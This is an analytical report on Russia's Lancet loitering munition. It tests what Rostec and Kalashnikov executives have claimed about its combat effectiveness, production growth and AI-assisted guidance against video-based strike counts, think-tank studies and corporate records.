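# What Rostec and Kalashnikov executives have claimed for the Lancet drone: combat record, output and artificial intelligence

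## Who makes the Lancet, and who speaks for it?

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, often called a "kamikaze drone" in newspapers. It carries a warhead, circles until someone chooses a target, and destroys itself in the strike. ZALA, a company in the city of Izhevsk, first showed the Lancet in June 2019 at an arms fair near Moscow, and Russian forces have used it in Ukraine since 2022. Much of the public praise for it has come from two men outside ZALA: Sergey Chemezov, who heads the state corporation Rostec, and Alan Lushnikov, president of the arms maker Kalashnikov. Both have reasons to speak well of the weapon, and the tie between their companies and ZALA is less clear than they make it sound.

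### How a crew uses it

A separate reconnaissance drone usually finds the target. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, which has served ZALA's founder with a notice of criminal suspicion, says ZALA's own reconnaissance drones find targets and Lancets attack them. An operator flies the Lancet using video from its camera. According to the NACP (2024), a Ukrainian anti-corruption agency that keeps a database of foreign parts in Russian weapons, the munition can stay in the air tracking a target until the operator commands it to dive. The video link is also used to confirm the hit, according to *Kalashnikov gunmaker working on new loitering munition*, a May 2023 story from the Russian state news agency TASS. The best-known count of Lancet strikes is based on published strike videos.

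The standard version has a range of about 40 km and weighs up to 12 kg at take-off, including a warhead of about 3 kg. Later versions carry a warhead of about 5 kg. The usual price estimate is 3 million roubles, or about $35,000. This is a rough figure that Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian drones, took from open Russian sources in 2023.

### What "artificial intelligence" can mean here

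The radio link is the weak point. Electronic warfare, which jams or deceives the radio and satellite signals that drones depend on, can cut the picture when the operator needs it most. Much of the talk about artificial intelligence in the Lancet concerns this problem, but people use the term for three abilities that differ a lot in who makes the decision.

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target, then software keeps the drone on it during the last part of the flight. If an operator marks a howitzer on the screen and the picture freezes when the drone is a kilometre away, the drone still flies to that howitzer.

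Target recognition means software labels what the camera sees. The operator sees, for example, a box marked "truck" around a shape at the edge of a wood, and then decides whether to attack it or fly on.

Autonomous target selection means that the drone, rather than a person, chooses the target. For example, a crew sends the drone to a stretch of road, and it picks a vehicle there and dives on it with nobody watching the video.

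These are easy to confuse. In June 2026 ZALA told TASS that a Lancet which loses its link can still finish its attack without human involvement. Балакирев's *Zala*, an item on the state broadcaster's news site, put "without human participation" in its headline. The word "finish" suggests that a person had picked the target before the link broke, which would make this terminal guidance. Ukrainian military intelligence made a similar distinction in March 2026, when ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* reported that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia was "attempting to implement elements of autonomous targeting".

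### From Rostec down to ZALA

Rostec is the holding company for a large part of Russia's arms industry. StateWatch's *Empire of war* (2025), by Ukrainian investigators, reports that it has more than 1,000 enterprises and roughly 700,000 employees. By 2025, Chemezov had run Rostec for 18 years. He and Vladimir Putin served together in the KGB in Dresden in the 1980s. Kalashnikov, best known for its rifles, is directly under Rostec. Lushnikov was its president in 2023 and still headed it in August 2026.

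Alexander Zakharov founded ZALA in 2004 as a private firm outside both Rostec and Kalashnikov, according to *Russian Military Drones* (Luzin, 2023), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States. Other accounts give 2003. Its first customer was the Russian police, followed by oil and gas companies, which used the drones to inspect pipelines. The defence ministry showed little interest. Luzin guesses that the imported commercial electronics made ZALA's drones look unreliable in combat and hard to fit into the army's command and communication systems. ZALA received military contracts only in 2016.

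At an arms exhibition in Abu Dhabi in February 2015, Kalashnikov's then chief executive, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the company had decided to buy 51 percent of ZALA and form a joint venture (Rusakova, 2015, *Kalashnikov to produce drones*). The Moscow Times (2015) described the purchase as complete and named Rostec as Kalashnikov's majority owner. Rostec's press release that May, *«Дочка» Концерна «Калашников»* (2015), called ZALA Kalashnikov's "daughter", the Russian term for a subsidiary, and quoted Zakharov as ZALA's general director. Luzin dates the purchase to some time after the 2016 contracts, but the earlier date is probably right because the 2015 statements come from the buyer and its owner.

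In February 2018 Rostec gave up its majority in Kalashnikov by selling 26 percent to Krivoruchko and his company for more than 1.5 billion roubles. It kept 25 percent plus one share, enough to block major decisions. Rostec's announcement, *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018), still listed Kalashnikov as holding 51 percent of ZALA. Multiplying the two stakes gives Rostec an indirect share in ZALA of about 13 percent. Shares are a poor measure of influence here, though. Chemezov said at the time that Kalashnikov "remains in sight of the government", and in August 2026 Lushnikov still described the company as under state control, according to Вести.ru's *В концерне "Калашников" заявили, что не работают с недружественными странами*.

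Later descriptions of the link between Kalashnikov and ZALA mostly come without percentages, and they don't agree:

- In May 2023 TASS wrote that ZALA was "part of the Kalashnikov Group".
- In August 2023 Chemezov told Putin that the Lancet and the KUB, an earlier ZALA design, were both "Kalashnikov products".
- A European sanctions listing of December 2023, which appears in OpenSanctions' *Statements*, a compilation of government records, has "part of the Kalashnikov Group" again, this time for LLC CST, the legal company behind ZALA. The wording is the same as TASS's and may derive from press reports, so it isn't clearly a second piece of evidence.
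- A later sanctions entry on Zakharov himself, linked to an EU act of 2025 and also collected by OpenSanctions, gives him the majority of LLC CST and Kalashnikov only "a significant shareholding".
- In March 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence wrote that ZALA was "affiliated" with Kalashnikov.

Zakharov and Kalashnikov cannot both have held a majority of the same company at the same time. Shares may have changed hands after February 2018, or the 51 percent may have been in a different company, since Rostec's 2015 release called ZALA a group of companies and LLC CST may be only one of them. The entry on Zakharov places the Lancet production site that Putin visited in September 2023 at a third firm, Aeroscan, which Zakharov's son owned until at least the following month. The published statements do not establish who controls ZALA today, but they support the claims that Kalashnikov has held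 a large stake since 2015 and that its president speaks publicly about ZALA's products.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Chemezov set out his interests himself when he presented Rostec's annual report to Putin on 7 August 2023. The Kremlin's *Meeting with CEO of Rostec State Corporation Sergei Chemezov* (2023) records the conversation. He said the state defence order, the government's yearly purchase of arms, was "the main goal for our companies", which received about half of it. Revenue had grown 2.5 percent to 2.1 trillion roubles, but net profit had fallen by about three quarters in a year, from 163 billion to 39 billion. Chemezov attributed the fall mainly to additional state orders with "zero or even negative profitability", and said that profits on civilian goods covered the losses.

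These figures make it less likely that Chemezov praises the Lancet because Rostec profits from each sale. He gave no separate figure for drones, which may earn more than the average. But if state orders as a whole earn next to nothing, the more plausible gain is political. Rostec had invested 292 billion roubles in 2022, much of it to expand military production, and was short of 23,000 workers. It needed the president to believe that the money was well spent. Chemezov named the Lancet and the KUB (the official translation has "Cube") among the weapons that had shown "brilliant performance", and Putin joined in the praise and asked for more of them.

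Luzin's account of the industry supports this. He writes that once drones became a presidential priority in the years after 2008, state corporations, agencies and regional elites competed for the money through the bureaucracy rather than in a real market. In such a system, praising a product to the president partly takes the place of advertising. Rostec also has public relations staff. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2025), a sanctions act, lists Vasily Brovko, a Rostec director whose job includes public relations for Chemezov personally.

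Lushnikov also has foreign customers to consider. In November 2023 the head of Russia's arms export agency said that the Lancet was not for export because the army needed every one. Permission to export it came only in February 2026. In August 2026 Lushnikov told TASS that friendly countries had shown "colossal" interest in Kalashnikov's drones, and Lenta.ru's *На оружие России появился колоссальный запрос* (2026) repeated the remark. He was talking about the company's drones in general, so the remark is not evidence of demand for the Lancet in particular. According to Вести.ru, he also said that the state decides whom Kalashnikov works with and on what terms. The company's foreign sales therefore depend on official favour.

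By then he also had a newer product to promote. *Глава "Калашникова" заявил о радикально изменившемся характере боев в зоне СВО* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, reports him saying that the drones Kalashnikov began making in 2023 were no longer in such demand. He then announced the KUB-10ME, which has a range of over 100 km and a homing head that uses AI. He did not name the Lancet, which predates 2023, so it would be a mistake to read the remark about demand as his verdict on it.

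Zakharov probably has the most direct financial interest of the three. If the sanctions entry is right that he owns most of LLC CST, most of its profits belong to him.

### How a claim reaches the press

Most of these statements start as a few sentences given to a Russian news agency or newspaper: TASS, the state-owned RIA and its foreign service Sputnik, or the business daily Kommersant. The TASS story of May 2023 is typical. TASS asked Lushnikov whether Kalashnikov was developing a new loitering munition based on experience with the Lancet. He answered, "We are working in this direction and I can't disclose details", and added that the company must always improve its product. TASS then appended a paragraph on the Lancet's targeting systems, television link and 40 km range, none of it in quotation marks or attributed to Lushnikov. A hasty summary can easily attribute the range figure to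 him.

One interview can also look like many reports. On 9 August 2026 TASS's director general, Andrei Kondrashov, interviewed Lushnikov. His remark about the changed character of the fighting appeared the same day in Российская газета, in Коммерсантъ's *Глава «Калашникова» заявил о радикальном изменении характера боев на Украине* (2026) and, in Serbian, in Sputnik Србија's *Начин ратовања се радикално мења у СВО* (2026). All three outlets relied on one source, who was describing his own company's products. Российская газета mentioned the KUB-10ME, while Коммерсантъ reported that a "Kub-2" with AI had finished state trials. Lushnikov may well have discussed both. Neither is a Lancet, but all three are loitering munitions that someone has advertised as having AI, which is how a claim about one ends up attached to another.

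The Russian press also relays praise from outsiders. In September 2026 a drone specialist, Denis Fedutinov, told TASS that ZALA belonged to the world elite of drone makers. Lenta.ru headlined its report *Создателей «Ланцета» назвали мировой элитой в сфере БПЛА* (2026), roughly "The Lancet's creators have been called a world elite in drones". The headline doesn't name Fedutinov, so someone who reads only that could take it for an official's opinion or an industry ranking.

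Foreign trade publications get their information from Russian media or at arms fairs. The drone trade site sUAS News ran Rusakova's 2015 article on the ZALA purchase under the byline of a Russian outlet. At a fair near Moscow in August 2021, Zakharov told Janes, the British defence publisher, that the KUB had completed the main stage of its state testing. Janes is respected, but this information still came from the manufacturer.

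Local reporting might have offered a check on all this, since ZALA's offices are in Izhevsk. One outlet there, Izhevsky Venik, covered the company. In February 2024 it said that kidnappers had seized its journalist and returned him about 24 hours later, and that the police had declined to investigate. The Moscow Times (2024) reported the allegation and the outlet's decision to take "a pause" because it "lacks the resources to confront Zala Aero".

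## Does the combat record bear out the praise?

The combat record largely bears out the executives' praise of the Lancet against artillery, but the evidence on tanks is much weaker. None of the executives gave figures, so their claims can only be checked against counts that other people made from videos, most of which Russians chose to publish.

### The praise in order

The praise began on 8 June 2022, when Rostec said in TASS's *Kamikaze drones successfully used in Russia's special operation in Ukraine* that the KUB and the Lancet "have proven their worth in combat conditions" and had "high accuracy". TASS named no executive, and Rostec gave no strike count or example of a target. Outsiders could not have checked the claim, because the first public video of a Lancet strike in Ukraine appeared only in July. Russia had tested the Lancet in Syria in 2020, so the claim may rest on some combat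 experience, but Rostec was describing its use in Ukraine.

Next, Kalashnikov's president, Lushnikov, said in TASS's *Russian army begins to actively use ZALA drones* (2022) that the army had started to make active use of ZALA's aircraft. The page is dated 23 September but has a dateline of 24 August, so this is probably one statement that readers could mistake for two. He was talking about how much the army used ZALA drones in general, including unarmed ones, rather than how well they worked. Oddly, he cited "publications" rather than anything the army had told him. The praise in the article's next paragraph is Rostec's from June, which TASS added as background.

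Chemezov gave his own view to Sputnik (2023) on 27 January 2023. In answer to a question about the army's shortage of drones, he said that Lancets were in use "intensively and very efficiently". The first adverb looks like an exaggeration. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, give monthly figures from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that counts Lancet strikes from published videos. LostArmour found 23 strikes in January 2023, the fewest of any month that year, against 134 in August. Even if Russians published only a third of their strikes, that makes about two a day along the whole front. "Efficiently" holds up better. (A similar phrase from that August, "very effective results", is Putin's own, as Sputnik's *Putin Praises Russia's Drone Power, Urges Rostec to Ramp Up Production* (2023) makes clear.)

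The boldest claim came from Alexander Mikheyev, head of the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, in Dubai on 18 November 2025. He said that munitions of the Lancet-E system "currently have the world's longest record of combat use". TASS's *Lancet-E munition has widest combat use in the world* (2025) changed "longest" to "widest" in its headline, and in its first sentence described the Lancet-E as more intensively used than any similar munition. These are three different claims, and Mikheyev's quoted words support only the first. He named no rival or starting date. He also described the munitions as "in their updated form", which makes the claim harder to believe, because an updated version has a shorter history than the original.

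### What the videos show

Oryx, a Dutch website that lists equipment losses from photographs and video, made one of the first independent counts. The count ran from November 2022 to early March 2023 and recorded 113 hits and 41 misses for Lancets and KUBs together. Lancets made about 110 of the hits and 33 of the misses, a hit rate of 77 percent, while the KUB had 3 hits and 7 misses. Rostec had credited both drones with high accuracy, but this small sample supports that claim only for the Lancet.

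The type of target also matters. Lancets destroyed 29 of the 49 guns they hit and damaged the other 20. They hit ten tanks but destroyed only one. Oryx listed the other nine as "struck", its term for equipment that did not seem seriously damaged. The warhead is light, and even a direct hit may not destroy the target.

LostArmour's count is much larger and covers more of the war. The January 2025 figures below come from www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). The number of misses in that row is the total minus the other categories.

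| LostArmour tally to | Strikes | Destroyed | Damaged | Missed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | 667 | 210 (31%) | 355 (53%) | 48 | 52 |
| 28 February 2024 | 1,163 | 363 (31%) | 615 (53%) | 92 | 91 |
| January 2025 | 2,806 | 738 (26%) | 1,444 (51%) | 207 | 417 |

The share of destroyed targets fell during 2024. LostArmour added 1,643 strikes between the last two tallies, and 375 of them, or 23 percent, destroyed the target. Part of the fall comes from strikes with no confirmed result, which rose from 8 percent of the earlier entries to 20 percent of the new ones. Without those strikes, the share still drops from 34 to 28 percent. Better Ukrainian protection would explain this, though LostArmour may also have revised older entries.

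### Why the failures are undercounted

All these percentages are shares of published strikes, and nobody outside Russia knows the number of launches. The Lancet's camera films its approach and the reconnaissance drone usually films the impact, so most strikes are recorded, but someone has to decide to publish the footage. A Lancet that loses its link or is intercepted on the way makes poor propaganda and may leave no footage worth watching. Still, Oryx found that Russians also uploaded misses and even strikes on obvious decoys.

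The way crews attack probably makes the problem worse. By 2024, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, they typically launched Lancets (or Scalpels, another loitering munition) one after another until one hit. If the first two miss, the third hits and only the third video appears online, the success rate looks like 100% when it was actually one in three.

In the February 2024 tally, 363 of 1,163 strikes destroyed their targets, a rate of 31 percent. If there was also one unpublished failed launch for every published strike, those 363 came from 2,326 launches, and the rate was about 16 percent. That assumption is arbitrary, and the true number of unpublished failures could be much lower or higher.

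Even if only 16 percent of Lancets destroyed their targets, the Lancet would not be a bad weapon. Russia would need between six and seven per destroyed target, at a total cost of roughly $225,000 if each costs $35,000. In November 2023 Kyiv Post put the value of the threatened tanks, guns and air defence systems in the millions of dollars.

Media reports mostly err in the Lancet's favour. www1.ru got its 77 percent figure by adding damaged targets to destroyed ones, and it described published strikes as launches. *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (Defensemirror, 2025) lists more than 1,070 towed howitzers as destroyed. That is very hard to reconcile with LostArmour's tally from ten months earlier, which recorded 760 attacks on howitzers and 738 destroyed targets of all kinds. Defensemirror probably counted targets as losses.

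Sputnik's *Russian Lancet Drone* (2026) went further and claimed that the Lancet had "taken out over 4,000 pieces of military hardware", counting every strike as a kill. At LostArmour's January 2025 rate, 4,000 strikes would mean a little over 1,000 destroyed targets. ZALA, the drone's maker, claimed that about 200 pieces of equipment had been destroyed since the start of 2025, but it cited "open sources", so its figure probably comes from the same videos and adds little evidence.

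### What opponents and analysts thought

The British Ministry of Defence, which had no reason to flatter Rostec, also rated the Lancet highly in 2023. It judged that the Lancet had "highly likely been one of the most effective new capabilities" Russia had fielded in the previous 12 months. It also called the drone a "step change", because Russia had until then used small drones mainly for reconnaissance. Forces News' *Ukraine* carries the text, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians deploy Lancet drones for strikes on Ukraine's artillery* (2023) dates to 1 November. The quoted passages contain no data.

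General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander of Ukraine's armed forces, wrote in *Modern Positional Warfare and How to Win in It* (2023) that Russia had begun to use the Lancet "quite widely and effectively" against artillery, and that countering it was "quite difficult". He was partly arguing for more equipment, which gave him some reason to stress threats, and the same sentence also covers Russian reconnaissance drones. Still, he had little reason to name the Lancet unless it was harming his gunners.

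In April 2024, the RUSI analysts Bronk and Watling gave a more detailed judgement in *Mass Precision Strike*, having interviewed Ukrainian commanders and inspected a Lancet and the damage it did. They credited the Lancet with a "fairly reliable effect" on targets without reactive armour, the explosive blocks that protect many tanks, which fits Oryx's split between guns and tanks. They thought two or three Lancets might reasonably destroy one target, which implies a success rate of 33 to 50 percent, somewhat higher than LostArmour's 31 percent. They also argued that immobilising most of the vehicles is enough to stop an armoured attack, because artillery and cheaper drones can finish them off. On that view, many of the strikes in LostArmour's "damaged" column were successes.

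Two years later, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tried to measure the Lancet's effect on the wider battle. Russia had adopted it mainly to hit Ukrainian guns, which were more accurate than Russian ones and sometimes outranged them. If it worked, Russia should have needed less shelling where it used more Lancets. Over about 130 weeks in three sectors, the correlation between Lancet strikes and Russian shelling was between −0.28 and −0.31, so Russia tended weakly to shell less in weeks with more Lancet strikes. Lancets could also have been filling in when shells ran short, so the analysts tested whether the strikes came first. Shelling did tend to fall in the three weeks after a rise in strikes, but the margin of error for each week included zero. They call the Lancet's impact "modest but discernible", which seems slightly generous because the result could be due to chance.

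The evidence on how Ukrainian gunners behaved is more convincing. Crews left their guns after firing to avoid Lancets, and moving a gun risked an attack on the road. Lancets could therefore keep a howitzer from firing without hitting it, an effect that doesn't appear in any count of strikes.

### Nets, decoys and interceptors

Crews can repair much of what a Lancet damages, and LostArmour cannot tell from a strike video which guns went back into service. Ukrainian forces have also got better at preventing such damage.

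Ukraine's early defence against the Lancet was netting. In autumn 2022 a camouflage net stopped two Lancets aimed at a T-72 tank, and a year later Kyiv Post judged nets and metal frames the most effective defence so far. Several layers of net reliably protected a gun from the smaller Lancet, which has a 1 kg warhead, but were less effective against the larger one, whose operator could set off the warhead after it hit the net. Russia then added a laser sensor that detonates the warhead at a distance, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026). During 2024 Ukrainian gunners began moving each gun between "cold" hides, where they sheltered it between missions, and "hot" hides, ideally several per gun, from which they fired.

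Decoys, by contrast, make Russia waste Lancets. Oryx had found four strikes on Ukrainian decoys by March 2023. Someone counting losses may also mistake a convincing decoy for a destroyed howitzer.

Interceptor drones seem to be the more serious problem now. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology cluster, told Ukrainska Pravda in 2026 that interceptors were eroding the Lancet's effectiveness by bringing down both Lancets and reconnaissance drones. Losing a reconnaissance drone can be as bad as losing a Lancet, because the reconnaissance drone also relays the operator's signal. Russia has responded with a system for evading interceptors. Brave1 has an interest in making Ukrainian drones look good, but strike counts give its claim some support. LostArmour recorded just over 1,800 strikes in 2024, or about 150 a month. The total then rose from 2,806 in January 2025 to somewhat over 4,000 that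 November, or closer to 120 a month. These are rough figures from different compilers, and the lower rate may only mean that Russians published fewer videos.

### Beside the cheap drones

Russia now has far more of another precision weapon, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target through its camera. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimates that Russia made around two million of them in 2025. Bronk and Watling priced one at $800 to $1,800 in 2024 and reported that only about one in five reached a target. Even at the upper price, that works out to $9,000 for each drone that reaches a target, about a quarter of the cost of a single Lancet. Jakub Jajcay, who fought in Ukraine, later gave a higher hit rate of 43 percent. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite his figure and conclude that FPV drones now contribute more than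 artillery to attacks on unarmoured targets.

This leaves the Lancet with a narrower job. FPV drones have a short range and often need several hits to destroy an armoured vehicle, while the Lancet can reach guns, radars and air defences tens of kilometres behind the front. Rubicon, a Russian drone unit known for developing new tactics, appears to use both. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Ukrainians were hanging nets along highways to stop both FPV drones and Lancets.

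Accounts differ on how much the Lancet still achieves at long range. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian regiment that flies the Bulava, a drone of the same type, told Ukrainska Pravda that the Bulava was "our response" to the damage Lancets had done. Oleksandr Karpiuk, who serves in another drone unit, wrote that Russian videos had not shown long-range strikes on high-end air defences for some time. Both men were praising Ukrainian drones. They could both be right, since Kolesnyk was talking about the war so far and Karpiuk about its recent phase.

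## How much did production rise?

Russia almost certainly built many more Lancets in 2024 than in 2022, but Rostec, Kalashnikov and ZALA have not announced how many. They gave multipliers, usually without a starting figure, and several of the best-known ones were for other drones. Outside evidence suggests ZALA made between 800 and 3,500 Lancets in 2023.

| Date | Speaker | Product | Claimed rise | Compared with |
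|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2023 | Chemezov | Kalashnikov's drones | "expanding" | not stated |
| 26 May 2023 | Lushnikov | Loitering munitions and reconnaissance drones | "several times" in 2024 | not stated |
| 16 July 2023 | Russian state television, at ZALA's factory | Lancet | 50 times (3 times in another summary) | start of the war (not stated for the 3) |
| 7 August 2023 | Chemezov | Lancet and KUB | more to come, no figure | not stated |
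| Probably early 2024 | Zakharov | "high-precision weaponry" | 50 times | start of the war |
| 15 February 2024 | Lushnikov | KUB and Tachyon, a reconnaissance drone | 10 times in 2024 | 2023, by implication |
| 23 October 2024 | Chemezov | Drones of one unnamed holding | 4 times in 2023, then deliveries to triple | 2022, then probably 2023 |
| December 2024 | Bekkhan Ozdoev, Rostec | Drones of one unnamed company | almost 4, then 3, then 1.5 times | the year before, each time |

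### Three times or fifty times?

In January 2023 Chemezov told Sputnik that Rostec was ready to supply whatever drones the defence ministry needed and that Kalashnikov "is expanding its production". He mentioned Lancets only in the next sentence.

Lushnikov went further on 26 May, when he announced a new drone division. *Kalashnikov Group sets up drone-producing unit, boosts output several-fold* (TASS, 2023) quotes him in the present tense, saying "we are expanding output several-fold". Faulconbridge's Reuters report of the same day, *Russian arms maker Kalashnikov boosts output of kamikaze drones*, instead describes a plan, with Lushnikov saying that Kalashnikov would be able to multiply its output in 2024. That November, another Reuters story, *Russia not exporting Lancet drones as domestic demand high* (Kelly, 2023), gave Kalashnikov's May promise as an increase "by several times this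 year", in an article about the Lancet. Either Kalashnikov made a second statement in May or the November story has the wrong year.

The new division probably had little to do with the Lancet. Rostec's *In 2023, Kalashnikov Increased Special-Purpose Equipment Production by 45%* reports that the division fulfilled a state contract for KUB munitions and their launchers, and shipped the first upgraded batch in December 2023. This also suggests that Lushnikov meant the KUB when he said in August 2026 that demand had fallen for the drones Kalashnikov began making in 2023.

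The boldest claim about Lancet production came on 16 July 2023, when the state channel Rossiya 1 showed Zakharov's factory in a converted shopping centre. *Russian TV Report About 'Lancet' Kamikaze Drones* (2023), from MEMRI, an American group that monitors foreign broadcasts, summarised the claim as a fifty-fold rise since the start of the war. *Russia triple production of updated ZALA Lancet kamikaze drones and launchers*, from the trade site Army Recognition, cited a tweet about the same broadcast and reported that production had tripled. The fifty-fold figure is better attested, because *War of drones*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, quotes the broadcast directly. The two figures could both be true if they cover different periods. For example, if ZALA made 4 Lancets a month before the war, 67 a month at the start of 2023 and 200 a month by July, output would have risen fifty-fold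 since the invasion and tripled that year.

Those numbers are invented, but they show how little "fifty-fold" means here. The Lancet completed its trials only in 2021, so ZALA may have been making very few when the war began. Zakharov repeated the multiplier when the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, visited the Aeroscan plant, probably in early 2024. Defense Mirror's *ZALA Group Announces Fifty Fold Surge in High Precision Weapons Production* notes that the company did not specify which weapons. If he meant Lancets, and both claims count from the start of the war, then output had not grown since July, but it is more likely that "fifty-fold" had become a stock phrase.

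Pro-war Telegram channels and state television then supplied the missing numbers. The channels wrote that Russia had already made 200,000 Lancets, and a television programme spoke of 40,000 to 45,000 a month, according to Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst interviewed by Ukrinform. He counted 39 Lancets in the broadcast's main warehouse shot. He also saw only two production halls, workers assembling drones by hand, and mirrored columns that made the warehouse look fuller. He estimated that Russia made 50 to 100 a month. That seems too low, since LostArmour found 135 strikes in July 2023, but he was surely right to reject the larger figures.

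On 25 July, Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, confirmed that production was growing but questioned the claimed volumes. Ukrainian News Agency's *Russia increasing production of Lancets* translates his remark as "Volumes are propaganda, but this is a factor that cannot be written off." RBC-Ukraine's *Russia increases production of Lancets, although lies about the volumes* (2023) has the softer "may be propaganda", although its headline accuses Russia of lying. Yusov gave no estimate. He was also asking for more weapons, which gave him a reason to stress the threat, but he had little reason to help Russian television by confirming the growth.

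### What Chemezov told Putin

Two weeks later, on 7 August 2023, Chemezov and Putin discussed the Lancet twice in one meeting. According to the Kremlin transcript, after first praising the drone, Chemezov said Rostec was making everything the defence ministry required and "meeting the demand in full". Putin answered that Russia needed to make a larger share of its newest weapons. Chemezov said Rostec was working on that, and Putin named the T-90 tank and "Lancets and the like".

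Chemezov later returned to the Lancet and the KUB. This time Putin said that the manufacturers had promised him to step up production and were keeping their promise, "but production needs to be increased even more". Chemezov replied, "We will work on that", and turned to anti-drone equipment.

The two men's statements may be compatible. Chemezov had just said that Rostec had fulfilled 99.5 percent of the state defence order in 2022, so by "demand" he probably meant what the ministry had ordered. A company can deliver every drone in a contract while the army at the front wants many more. But the exchange is poor evidence of how fast output was growing. On the Lancet, Chemezov committed only to work on it. He gave Putin exact numbers for helicopters (296 in 2022, up from 134) but none for drones, perhaps for secrecy, since the Kremlin published the conversation.

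### Tenfold, for the KUB

On 15 February 2024 Lushnikov promised Shoigu that Izhevsk Unmanned Systems, which belongs to Kalashnikov, would increase its drone output ten times that year. TASS identified the company as the maker of the KUB and the Tachyon, and attributed the increase to a new workshop of 5,800 square metres with 360 extra jobs. Luzin lists the company separately from ZALA, so the promise did not cover the Lancet.

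Later that year Kalashnikov announced that it had increased production capacity tenfold. Army Recognition's *Russia Increases KYB Loitering Munitions Production Capacity Tenfold* makes clear that this again concerned the KUB. This is a weaker claim than the one Lushnikov made in February, because a plant with ten times the capacity makes ten times as many drones only if it can also get the motors, electronics and workers.

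News reports of a production claim can leave out which product it covered. *Russian industry pushes for advanced drone training, UAV production*, published by the Australian trade site Defence Connect, reported that Kalashnikov planned to increase its drone production tenfold, and mentioned Izhevsk Unmanned Systems only as the place where Lushnikov had spoken. Chemezov had called the Lancet a Kalashnikov product, and anyone who knew it as one would naturally have assumed that the increase included it.

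### Eighteenfold, for an unnamed company

Chemezov gave his own figures on 23 October 2024, in a speech to the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. According to TASS's *Supplies of UAVs for special op to be tripled*, he said that one Rostec holding had quadrupled its drone output between 2022 and 2023, and that he expected deliveries to triple by the end of 2024. TASS applied the tripling to Rostec as a whole, though his words could equally refer to the one holding. The only drone he named was the Supercam, a reconnaissance aircraft.

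In December Ozdoev, who oversees Rostec's weapons and ammunition companies, gave a longer series of figures to the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda. According to www1.ru's *Breaking Records*, he said one company had raised its output of military drones almost fourfold in 2023 and planned to triple it in 2024, then raise it another 1.5 times in 2025. Together, these increases would make output in 2025 almost 18 times that of 2022. Ozdoev did not give the starting number, so the number of drones can't be calculated from his figures. Only the 2023 increase was complete when he spoke, so the rise he reported as fact was about fourfold.

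The first two steps match Chemezov's, so both men were probably describing the same company. *Who, How and Where Buys Components for the Deadliest Suicide Drones* (Romanovskiy, 2023), a June investigation for the Russian outlet IStories, reported that Zakharov held 50.85 percent of LLC CST, ZALA's main company, and Kalashnikov the rest. Rostec could therefore hardly call ZALA one of its own holdings. Kalashnikov or Izhevsk Unmanned Systems would fit better. If it was Izhevsk Unmanned Systems, the planned increase for 2024 had shrunk from tenfold to threefold since February.

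### Is there a number anywhere?

Romanovskiy had documents showing that LLC CST sold drones to the military for 5.3 billion roubles in 2022 and the first part of 2023. At the usual estimate of 3 million roubles each, that would buy about 1,770 Lancets, or roughly 100 a month. The true number was probably lower, because ZALA also sells reconnaissance drones, but it could be higher if the documents are incomplete or the army pays less than the usual estimate. The accounts of Aeroscan, which belonged to Zakharov's son, also suggest real growth, with revenue rising tenfold after the invasion to 3.8 billion roubles in 2022.

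Alexei Krivoruchko, a former Kalashnikov chief who had become a deputy defence minister, said that Russia made 3,500 drones of all types in 2023. In the Forbes article *Ukrainian Attack May Have Crushed Production of Russia's Deadliest Drone*, Hambling (2024) guessed that two-thirds of them were Lancets, or about 2,300. He reached about the same number by assuming two failed launches for each of the 779 strikes that LostArmour published for that year. Hambling thought the two results fitted "extremely well", but each depends on a ratio he assumed. If Lancets were one-third of the total, the first method would give fewer than 1,200.

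The two figures seem safer to use as limits on 2023 production. Russia used at least 779 Lancets that year and, if Krivoruchko's total is right and complete, made no more than 3,500. Some of the Lancets it used may have been made in 2022, so even the lower limit is approximate. To reach the claimed 40,000 a month, ZALA would have to make more than eleven times Krivoruchko's annual total every month.

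### What happened after 2023

LostArmour counted 285 strikes in the first 29 days of May 2024, about twice the peak of the previous summer. Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* suggested that Russia had built up a stockpile or that production had accelerated. A stockpile could explain one record month but not the whole year, for which LostArmour counted just over 1,800 strikes, about 2.3 times its 2023 total. Unless Russians had begun to publish a much larger share of their strike videos, ZALA must have been making more Lancets.

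The rate of published strikes then fell by about a fifth in 2025, when Ozdoev's unnamed company was supposed to grow by half. Output may have stopped growing, or interceptors may have brought down more Lancets before they could produce a video. *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* (Safronov, October 2026) reported that one drone unit had launched about 100 Lancets on a single sector of the front. That favours the second explanation, although one unit may not be typical.

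Stepanenko, Mappes and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for the Study of War wrote in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update July 25, 2025* that Russia had modernised the Lancet but had "yet to scale Lancet use on the battlefield". They cited a Ukrainian expert who said Russian forces had practically stopped using Lancets in 2023 and turned to the Molniya, a cheaper strike drone. LostArmour's figures for 2024 are very hard to reconcile with that claim. The expert's reasons are more persuasive. He pointed to the Lancet's price and its need for a highly trained operator. If he is right about these, the army may not want many more Lancets, however many ZALA can build.

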